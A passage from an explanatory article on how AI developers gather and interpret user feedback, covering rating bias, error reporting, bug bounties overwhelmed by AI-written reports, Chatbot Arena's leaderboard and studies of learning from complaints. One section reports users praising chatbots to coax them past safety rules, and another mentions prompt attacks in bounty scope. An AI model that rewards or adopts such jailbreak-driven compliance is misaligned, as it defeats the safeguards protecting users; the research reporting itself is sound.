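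OpenAI's terms also reward sharing two kinds of material that require someone to think about what a good answer looks like. An organisation can share its *evaluations*, the tests it has written to check whether a model does its particular job well, and OpenAI then runs up to seven a week for free. It can also share the data it uses to train its own version of a model by reinforcement learning, and pay less to run the resulting model. Evaluations are especially useful to a developer because they record what specialists in fields such as law or accounting would accept. The remaining option is a thumbs-down button for staff who try out models in OpenAI's testing tool, for which the terms list no reward.

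Paying individuals for judgements is less common. The voting site Yupp has paid members of the public to compare answers, and annotators do this for a living. Buying judgements costs more than buying traffic because somebody has to check whether the ratings were careful, which is much harder than counting tokens.

### Default settings in place of payment

Developers offer businesses free tokens and discounts because they need permission to train on the businesses' data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business data unless the customer turns this on, and xAI stated in its *Frequently Asked Questions* in early 2025 that it did not train on customers' data without notice. For consumers, companies usually have training switched on by default, so they don't need to pay for the data.

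The default setting can make a large difference even if users care very little about it. Suppose that only 5% of a million users ever change a privacy setting. The company then gets conversations from 950,000 people if training is on by default, but from only 50,000 if it is off. To close that gap with payments, it would have to persuade another 900,000 people to turn training on.

In 2024, X, the social network formerly called Twitter, quietly switched on a setting that let xAI train its chatbot, Grok, on users' posts and their conversations with Grok. The setting applied whether or not someone had a subscription, according to Landian News' *X/Twitter Now Defaults to Sharing Your Data with AI for Training*. Users could turn it off only on the website, Windows Central reported in *Elon Musk calls Grok 'the most powerful AI by every metric'*.

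Anthropic moved towards the same kind of default in August 2025. Until then it had not normally trained on consumers' chats, except those they submitted as feedback. It then announced that it would train on new chats and coding sessions from its free, Pro and Max plans unless the user opted out. Existing users were shown a notice with the switch already set to allow training. ChatGPT users on personal plans also have to turn training off themselves. Both defaults apply to paid personal plans, so people who pay $20 a month may also be supplying training data.

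Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API instead let it use what developers sent through the free service to improve its products, but not what they sent through the paid one. This comes close to putting a price on the data, since developers know what it costs to keep it private. But a developer who sends thoughtful corrections still gets the same free service as one who sends nonsense.

No large chatbot company appears to publish the share of its users who opt out of training. That share would be hard to interpret, because people who leave training on may be happy to help, may not care, or may never have seen the setting. The survey finding that 82% of people consider chatbot data sensitive suggests that many of them are not happy to help. A company would learn much more about what users want by asking them to choose between two options with neither preselected.

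A default also can't make users judge answers. The 950,000 users in the example supply their conversations, but the company must still search them for corrections and complaints, and it learns nothing from a user who noticed a wrong date and closed the window.

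## Product logs and error reports: who responds and who stays silent

Product logs are a better guide than surveys to how often people rate answers, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of Cider Chat, an assistant inside the code editor that Google's programmers use. The study covered 372 people picked at random from those who had sent the assistant more than ten requests between March 10 and May 11, 2025. Over those nine weeks, they wrote about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, or in 0.6% of turns. Those clicks came in about 120 conversations, 2% of the total.

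These programmers have more reason than most to rate answers, because their colleagues build the tool. Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot were even rarer, at about 0.1%.

Nam and colleagues tried to get more feedback from the logs by treating the mood of each message as a reaction to the answer before it. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort every message except the first in a conversation into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model often misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so they had it pick out the part the programmer had written and classify only that. About 7% of all messages came out negative and 1% positive, which together gave 13 times as many reactions as the thumbs ratings.

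Two of the researchers checked these labels by reading a sample of messages in context. The model's label matched theirs for 75% of messages overall, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. The neutral figure matters most because about three-quarters of all messages got that label. If a quarter of those contained a judgement, the model missed more than twice as many reactions as it found.

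Mood only weakly predicted whether people kept using the tool. The correlation between a programmer's average mood in one four-week period and their return in the next was 0.15, so mood accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Nam and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding conversations worth reading, and it seems well suited to that. Developers can't use it to determine whether an answer was correct, since a programmer may swear at a correct answer they don't understand.

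### Finding corrections in ordinary chats

A message can contain feedback without any emotion in it, as the correction about the Sydney Harbour Bridge did. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such messages in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. Of the 223, 77 contained feedback, 101 cases in all:

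| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and corrected it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

That is about a third of conversations, compared with under 4% in another analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations. Leaving out one-message chats, where no follow-up is possible, probably explains part of the gap. The broad definition probably explains more of it, since a request for clarification can be a complaint about the answer or just the next question. Users told the model the right answer in only 18 of the 101 cases.

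Don-Yehiya and colleagues then gave an open model, Mixtral, the five categories and had it mark the feedback in the same conversations. Of the 134 passages it marked, 58 were correct (43%), and it found 58% of the real cases. Many of its mistakes were debatable. For example, one user, after hearing how the chatbot worked, asked whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader labeled it a new question.

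The method produced 173,859 examples from the whole collection. If 43% of these were right, about 75,000 were real feedback. Mixtral is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. Negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1, which fits the prediction of the contribution game.

### How accurate ratings can mislead

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, and 10% of them are bad. Users rate 2% of the bad answers and 0.2% of the good ones, and every rating is accurate. The 10,000 bad answers get 200 thumbs-downs and the 90,000 good ones get 180 thumbs-ups. Of the 380 ratings, 53% are negative, so the chatbot looks more than five times as bad as it is. This is selection bias, and it follows a simple rule:

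$$\frac{\text{thumbs-downs}}{\text{thumbs-ups}} = \frac{\text{bad answers}}{\text{good answers}} \times \frac{\text{rating rate for bad answers}}{\text{rating rate for good answers}}$$

In this example, the true ratio of bad to good answers is 1 to 9, but users are ten times as likely to rate a bad answer, so the ratio among the ratings is 10 to 9. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this bias. After 10 million answers, the developer would have 38,000 ratings, and 53% would still be negative.

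A developer who knew how often users rate good and bad answers could calculate what share of the answers were bad, but can't work out those rates from the ratings alone. The same 380 ratings would come in if 20% of the answers were bad and users rated 1% of the bad answers and 0.225% of the good ones.

Some corrections need only data already in the logs. If programmers rate answers ten times as often as other users, but each group rates good and bad answers equally often, the developer can weight each group's ratings by the group's share of all answers. This requires knowing which group the silent users belong to, but not what they thought of the answers. It wouldn't work in the example, because the chance of a rating there depends on whether the answer was good, and the logs don't record that for unrated answers.

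To estimate the share of bad answers, the developer can take a random sample of all answers, rated or not, and have annotators or an LLM judge check them. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 bad answers, and the estimate would be within about two percentage points of the true share in 95% of such samples. If the checkers are accurate, this is much better than an estimate from 38,000 volunteered ratings. The developer could instead ask randomly chosen users for a rating, but some would ignore the question, which would bring back the same bias.

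Biased ratings can still help a developer compare two versions of a model, as long as users' rating habits stay the same. If a new version halves the share of bad answers to 5%, the negative share of ratings falls from 53% to 34%. If the new version instead makes just as many mistakes as the old one but in a warmer tone, and users become half as likely to click thumbs-down on a bad answer, the negative share falls to 36%. An A/B test based only on ratings would show almost the same improvement in both cases.

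Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a random sample of 100,000 conversations, regardless of how the user had reacted. The conversations came from WildChat, whose contributors got free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for making their chats public. Claude classified 63% of the conversations as containing a failure, and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Among conversations in which the user wrote more than once, this share was 50%.

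The 50% figure is more useful, because someone who writes a single message has no chance to complain in the chat. It is also roughly consistent with *ThoughtTrace*, where participants kept more than half of their dissatisfaction to themselves.

The failure rate of 63% deserves less trust. The most common silent failure was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops, but satisfied users stop too. Claude also made its final decision from a list of signals that three models had marked in each conversation, without rereading the conversation. Potts and Sudhof preferred this procedure because Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both models used it, but two models can agree and both be wrong. When four newer models answered 2,000 of the same opening messages, failures became much rarer and most were still silent, though that last result means little because no user saw the new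 answers.

### Dissatisfied users who leave

A random sample of answers still misses people who have stopped asking. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, a study from Apple, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) examined a smartphone voice assistant of the kind that sets alarms and reports the weather. Reviewers judged one request from each of about 14,000 people in August 2021. The researchers compared people who had received a helpful answer with similar people who had received an unhelpful one, accounting for device, type of request and previous activity.

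A day later, users who got the unhelpful answer were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again. After about a week, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

Over six months, a separate sample of 5,000 people showed a slower change. In their first month, new users phrased their requests in more varied and unusual ways than established users did, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on an unusual request as on a typical one. Later the new users' requests came to resemble everyone else's, because some of the people with unusual requests had given up and others had learned to ask only for what worked. The assistant's success rate could therefore rise even if the assistant did not improve.

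Surveys also overstate satisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to leave. Suppose 1,000 people used the assistant last month and 600 were satisfied. This month, 80% of the satisfied users return, but only 50% of the others do. Another 200 people who had used the assistant before last month also return, and 60% of them are satisfied. A survey of everyone now active would include 600 satisfied and 280 dissatisfied people, for a satisfaction rate of 68%, although the rate across all 1,200 people is 60%.

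Xiu and colleagues give the same two percentages, but they chose the 30-point gap in return rates as an illustration. With the 3.2-point gap they measured, the survey would be wrong by less than one point. The true effect is probably larger, because one unhelpful answer matters less than dissatisfaction with the whole product.

Xiu and colleagues recommend surveying everyone who has used a product, including people who have stopped, and studying new users' requests separately. The Cider Chat study did neither. It left out people with ten or fewer requests, which excluded roughly half of all users, including anyone who left after a few bad answers. Drop-out makes a product look better than it is, while a surplus of complaints makes it look worse, and a developer can't assume the two errors cancel out.

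### What a useful error report contains

Selection bias matters much less for error reports. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gets dates wrong needs a representative sample, but one well-documented report can reveal a fault that nobody at the company knew about.

The report has to let the developer reproduce the fault, which is harder with a chatbot than with most software because the same question may get a correct answer the next time. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting faults in AI systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since laws differ between countries. Users can reach Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products such as Cursor. Most of the channels' forms ask only for the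 model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

Longer forms would collect more of these details but would put people off. The forms in the comparison range from 7 fields, on an OpenAI form, to 53, on a form from the research organisation MITRE. A thumbs-down inside a chatbot reduces this trade-off because the company receives the conversation automatically, and the user only has to add what was wrong and how they know. In the bridge example, the user would add the year 1932 and ideally a source for it.

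Longpre and colleagues built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. People reporting a fault first answer whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system shows them which authorities to contact and doesn't accept a report, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply, six of which are compulsory. The system accepts reports of every kind of flaw, an approach that comes from a 2025 paper by Longpre and others.

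The person can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. This is useful because one fault can affect many companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their trials helped remove confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or gets faults fixed sooner.

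Developers use the errors that ordinary users flag. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This comparison is fair only if the old model also answers the questions again. If a model gets a question wrong half the time and a user flags one of the wrong answers, the same model will get it right half the time when asked again.

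A person who flagged an error also can't learn from a figure like 37.3% whether that error is gone. Few of the commenters in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had heard back from OpenAI. Anthropic gave users much more information when it publicly explained the three Claude Code faults, but those had affected many people. Even experienced researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they were unsure whether they could remain anonymous, publish what they had found, or learn who else would see it. Only three of the 12 channels allow anonymous reports.

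### Which faults earn a reward

People who find security faults can often get paid for reporting them. Google used to handle AI faults under its general programme on product abuse, but it now has a separate bounty for them with clearer rules on scope and rewards, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its bounties in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty for faults in generative AI, accepts reports about any company's systems.

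Bug bounty rules exclude most of what annoys ordinary users. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, meaning instructions written or hidden to make a model misbehave, but its bounty covers only three, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google directs complaints about the content of answers to other channels. OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms on the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne are also for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could lead to harm.

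Such rules exclude reports of a wrong opening date for a bridge, a flattering answer, a needless refusal, or a summary that leaves out the main point. OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest did reward reports of untruthful answers, but only for a month.

An open-ended bounty on ordinary mistakes would be very expensive. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day and 1% contained an error, people could claim payment for 10 million errors a day, and anyone short of money could find more by asking more questions. The developer would also learn little from most of these claims. It would do better to pay for serious mistakes it doesn't already know about, but somebody would have to read all the claims to find them.

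### Reports written with AI

Bounty programmes already have too many reports to read. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. During 2025 and early 2026, it received many worthless vulnerability reports written with AI. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first made people declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that this worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

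In March curl returned to HackerOne, which it had left a month earlier, but still paid nothing for reports (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By April the worthless reports had almost gone, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Between 15% and 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, and more of the rest described an ordinary bug. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and almost all showed signs of AI. In May Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg saying that curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

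Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but better AI tools arrived at about the same time, so we can't separate the two effects. People clearly kept reporting without payment. In the contribution game, the effort of reporting deters people. AI has removed most of that effort, but checking a report takes almost as much effort as before. Suppose each report takes three hours to check and 15% describe real vulnerabilities. The project then spends 20 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability it finds, not counting the time to fix it.

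The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced in advance. Since October 26 it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them.

Google has had more trouble with false reports. In October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products under one of its bounties, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google called the pause temporary. It had warned in March that some submissions described bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Google's and curl's experiences may have differed partly because Google still offered money and curl did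 not, though the two programmes differ in many other ways.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used software, also paused new submissions because of AI-written reports. Security Affairs reports that for some of its other bounties, Google now prefers a short report with a *reproducer*, a file or script that triggers the fault. A reviewer can run this and see at once whether the fault is real. A wrong answer from a chatbot is rarely as easy to confirm, because the reviewer still has to find out what the right answer is.

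## Public voting sites: evidence from unpaid and paid judges

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, asks people only which of two answers they prefer, so nobody has to check the answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026 visitors had voted more than 10 million times, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the resulting leaderboard when they launch a model.

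A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site picks two models, which answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can vote on reputation alone. Arena turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, but on a different scale. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, counting a tie as half a win, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51%.

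Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it lets them use the models for free. They get this access even if they vote carelessly, a weakness that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues saw in using free access as payment. Arena also hides the models' names until a visitor votes, which gives curious visitors a reason to vote but doesn't encourage them to read both answers first.

### Careless, dishonest and arbitrary votes

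Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much bad votes could distort the leaderboard. They took 55,000 published votes on 64 models and assumed all were honest. They then replaced some with random votes, to simulate visitors who didn't care, and recalculated the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st.

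Random votes don't favour any model. If a model wins 60% of honest votes against a rival, making a tenth of the votes random lowers its share to 59%, which still puts it ahead. Rankings should change mainly among models whose scores are close or depend on few votes, and the three test models together appeared in less than a tenth of the contests. Arena had collected about 2 million votes by October 2024, so the same share of random votes would probably have moved models less on the real leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues note that the share of indifferent voters is unknown.

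Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all push the rankings in the same direction. A lone visitor has little to gain from misreporting, but a company can gain a lot if its model climbs a leaderboard that customers read. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that 10% of votes came from people promoting a chosen model, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places. Collecting more votes doesn't help if the dishonest share stays the same. At the time, Arena tried to detect bots, limited the number of votes from each internet address, and looked for unusual voting patterns. Zhao and colleagues still submitted votes automatically, choosing "tie" every time to avoid affecting the rankings.

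Even careful judges often disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students written criteria and unlimited time to assess answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The highest of their 20 agreement scores was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. A site therefore can't identify careless voters just by looking for disagreement with the majority. Zhao and colleagues don't regard arbitrary votes on such open questions as useless, since an even split may correctly indicate that two models are about equally good.

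They suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. But this requires many votes from each person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed Arena's records from May 2023 to August 2024, which averaged fewer than four votes per IP address.

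A site could instead choose its judges, as the research recruitment site Prolific does for its rival evaluation, HUMAINE. HUMAINE selects people from different groups, weights their judgements to match census data, requires at least three exchanges with the models, and monitors participants for low effort. Prolific has a commercial interest in recommending recruited judges, but the design addresses two problems that Arena can't solve by attracting more visitors, because Arena doesn't control who comes or how long they stay.

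### Who receives the feedback

Each contest also gives the developers of the two models a prompt from a real person. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 2 million contests to examine how Arena distributes these prompts among developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

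| Models | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 20.4% |
| Google's | 19.2% |
| Other companies' closed models | 21.8% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

These shares differ partly because Arena shows some models much more often than others. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. The shares also depend on where the model runs. A developer that supplies its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to the model, while one whose model runs elsewhere may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

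LMArena objected in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that open models had received 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. But the two open categories in Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to 38.6%, so the two sides barely disagree about the numbers. LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. This is reasonable, since access to good models is all that visitors get in return for their votes, but it also means that the companies already in the lead collect the most feedback.

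To see what a developer could gain from this material, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 fixed questions in the style of Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that an LLM judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model. It does show that training on Arena's prompts helps a model with similar ones, a gain that would mislead readers who took the leaderboard as a measure of general quality.

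### Choosing the best private score

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under false names. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. A company that tests many versions can release the one with the highest score and never publish the others.

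Some of that score will be luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that this gap was within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that luck alone would not usually produce.

The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 10 or 20 versions could raise the best score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and the result depends heavily on it. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

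A rough calculation gives the same 11 points for the luckiest of 50 *identical* models with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's estimate seems to cover only luck. Real versions differ, and one that wins because visitors like its style will keep its lead however many votes arrive. LMArena considers this an advantage because, in its view, a good test should help a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will find the version best suited to Arena's visitors, who may want different things from everyone else.

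Willison criticised Arena's first public reply for skipping this point. Arena had said that it published scores only for models that companies released, but that policy lets a company release its best-scoring model and keep the other scores hidden.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many models as LMArena had capacity for. But it also promised to state in a future version of the policy that all developers may test several versions, so smaller developers may well have been unaware of this. It also planned to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had dropped out of the contests while LMArena listed only 47 as retired. If more than 10 models had been in private testing at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until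 it had collected 2,000 new votes.

These plans would remove much of the luck from a new model's score. They did not include Singh and colleagues' main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and cap how many versions a company could test at once. They also did not deal with careless or dishonest votes.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The chatbot may have got worse, as Claude Code did in March 2026, or the users may have changed. Chen and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because many models on Arena never change. OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, for example, is a dated version that stays the same when the company updates GPT-4.

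The study covered 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share rose in every one of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters did not become worse at telling stronger models from weaker ones. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. This share was less steady in 2023, when far fewer people voted. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed about as common as before.

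Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10, and a visitor accepts anything that scores at least 5. The visitor picks the first answer. A year later, the visitor expects at least 7 and rejects both, although the first answer is still better. Rising expectations can therefore lead people to reject answers they once accepted without changing how they rank them.

Harder questions, changes to the site or a different crowd of voters could also have produced more rejections. Chen and colleagues tried to rule these out by repeating the analysis on narrower sets of votes:

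| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy English questions with a single answer | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the site and the next | 1.03 |
| Votes from the same address over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Votes from the same address on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
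| Each address's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The third row is included because a company can run an unchanged model with new instructions or limits, which would often change the length of its answers. The rise appears in every row, but some of the smaller figures suggest that changes to the site or to how companies ran the models may have contributed to it.

The last three rows are the best evidence that the judges changed. Votes from the same address became harsher, which wouldn't have happened if a stricter crowd had only replaced a more generous one. Newcomers' first votes, cast before Arena could have influenced them, were also harsher than those of earlier newcomers. An address isn't always one person, though, since a whole office can share one.

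The most serious alternative explanation is still that users began asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues had labels for each prompt's language and difficulty but not its text. Someone who has learned what chatbots can do may ask for things that are harder in ways the labels don't capture, and the old models would then fail more often even if that person's standards hadn't changed.

If voters' standards did rise, better AI is the obvious reason, but the study can't prove it. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well. Seeing a strong model in one contest didn't make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that expectations change slowly. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes, which would affect their votes in the same way as higher expectations.

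The pace of the rise is also uncertain, because most pairs were on the site together for only a few months and Chen and colleagues estimated the long trend by combining many overlapping pairs. Among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

Across the whole site, visitors' standards rose about as fast as the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of contests in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023.

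### Using an old model as a yardstick

A company can correct for stricter judges by having people keep judging a model that it hasn't changed. Suppose that users reject 10% of a chatbot's answers in January and 16% in June, while their rejection rate for an unchanged model rises from 20% to 26%. The chatbot has probably not got worse, because both rates rose by the same amount. If the unchanged model's rate stays at 20% instead, the company should look for a fault in the chatbot.

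Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models. In the pairs that included each model, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company following any one of them would probably have thought it was getting worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted this from the model's own figures. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

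The correction also works if people's questions have become harder, as long as this affects the models equally. A company could also hold the questions fixed by saving some old questions and answers and asking new people to judge them. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one. If users now need more from a chatbot, a company that looks only at the corrected figure could miss that users have become unhappy.

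A thumbs-down is closer to a "both are bad" vote than to a vote for one of two answers, because the user compares the answer with what they expected. Expectations can change over time, so a developer who trains a reward model on several years of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be mixing different standards. A/B tests mostly avoid this problem because both groups rate their versions during the same weeks.

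### Arena and Yupp

Arena became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling detailed analyses of its users' judgements to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, meaning it would earn that much in a year if recent sales continued. Sales could fall, because customers pay for what they use and can buy less the next month. A year at that rate would bring in about $10 for every vote ever cast on the site, though customers pay for the analysis as well as the votes.

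Yupp, a similar site that opened to the public in June 2025, did pay its users. They compared answers from different models, picked the best and could explain why with labels such as "better style" or "faster", according to Bankless. Each prompt normally cost 50 credits. Users earned credits by giving feedback and could spend them on more prompts or exchange them for money.

In *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a Tom's Guide reporter earned $6 on Yupp in about half an hour. Yupp valued a thousand credits at $1 and capped withdrawals at $10 a day and $50 a month. These small payments could still become expensive for a company that had raised $33 million. Yupp eventually had over 1.3 million users, and if only 1% of them had withdrawn the maximum, it would have paid out $650,000 a month.

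Yupp announced in March 2026 that it was closing. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, wrote on X that its product had not matched what the market wanted closely enough (TelecomLive, *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*). A longer article on Infinity Compliance's site reports that several AI laboratories had been paying customers, and that Gupta mainly blamed the rise of agents, models that use outside tools and services to carry out tasks. "The future is not just models but agentic systems," he wrote. In his view, this made it hard for a business to survive on public comparisons of chatbots.

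Gupta's explanation doesn't involve the payments to users. A founder may prefer to blame the market rather than his own decisions, and Arena more than tripled its revenue in the six months after December 2025, while the market was going through the same change. But Arena had also added a way to compare agents, so its success doesn't prove him wrong.

Arena and Yupp differed in much more than pay, so comparing them does not establish that volunteers are a better basis for a business than paid judges. Arena started two years earlier, and AI companies were already citing its leaderboard when Yupp opened. It had also raised $250 million, more than seven times as much as Yupp. Arena could easily have done better even if payment had made no difference. The comparison also cannot show whether payment crowds out goodwill, because that would require paying people who had been voting for free.

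Revenue is also weak evidence of how carefully people judged. Arena could test whether payment improves votes by paying a random half of its visitors and including some contests where one answer is plainly wrong. It could then compare how often each group chose the right answer.

Businesses built on paid judgement can succeed. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says his company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply AI developers with human labelling. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web, about ten times Arena's.

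## Controlled tests: does user feedback improve a model's answers?

Researchers can test whether ordinary users' complaints make a model better by having it write answers with and without the complaint and comparing the results. The test is needed because the sums that AI developers pay for human judgement aren't evidence that these complaints help. Two groups have run it with complaints from real chats and disagree about whether they do.

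### The case against learning from complaints

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors were testing the models. The researchers read 109 conversations and marked every message in which a user reacted to the previous answer. In the longer conversations, these reactions made up more than half of the later messages, but few were praise.

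The researchers then had a language model find more examples, and found that in both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read through these requests, they saw that users tended to praise a chatbot when it complied with an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get round a model's safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward some of the behaviour that those rules forbid.

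It is hard to say how much. The difference in toxicity was small, and in WildChat the praised requests scored slightly higher for quality than random ones. Also, only about a quarter of the messages that the language model labelled as praise in the hand-marked conversations were actually praise.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the ones that wrote the originals, answer them again in two ways. For the "fresh" answer, it saw only the request. For the "informed" answer, it also saw the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored the answers:

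| Comparison | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats the original | 81% | 89% |
| Informed answer beats the original | 89% | 84% |
| Informed answer beats the fresh one | 48% | 44% |
| Same, but the reward model doesn't see the complaint | 19% | 9% |

Both kinds of new answer usually beat the original, but the informed answers did no better than the fresh ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from using a stronger model. For example, a model that can give the correct opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, 1932, will do so whether or not an earlier user complained about the answer 1923.

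The last row is weaker evidence against complaints than it appears. A reward model that sees only the first request cannot take into account wishes the user expressed later, and may give a lower score to an answer that meets them because it includes things the user doesn't appear to have asked for.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o mini's answers. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for testing. WildBench has questions from real chats, which are more than five times as long on average. These are the results for training on WildChat, where higher scores are better:

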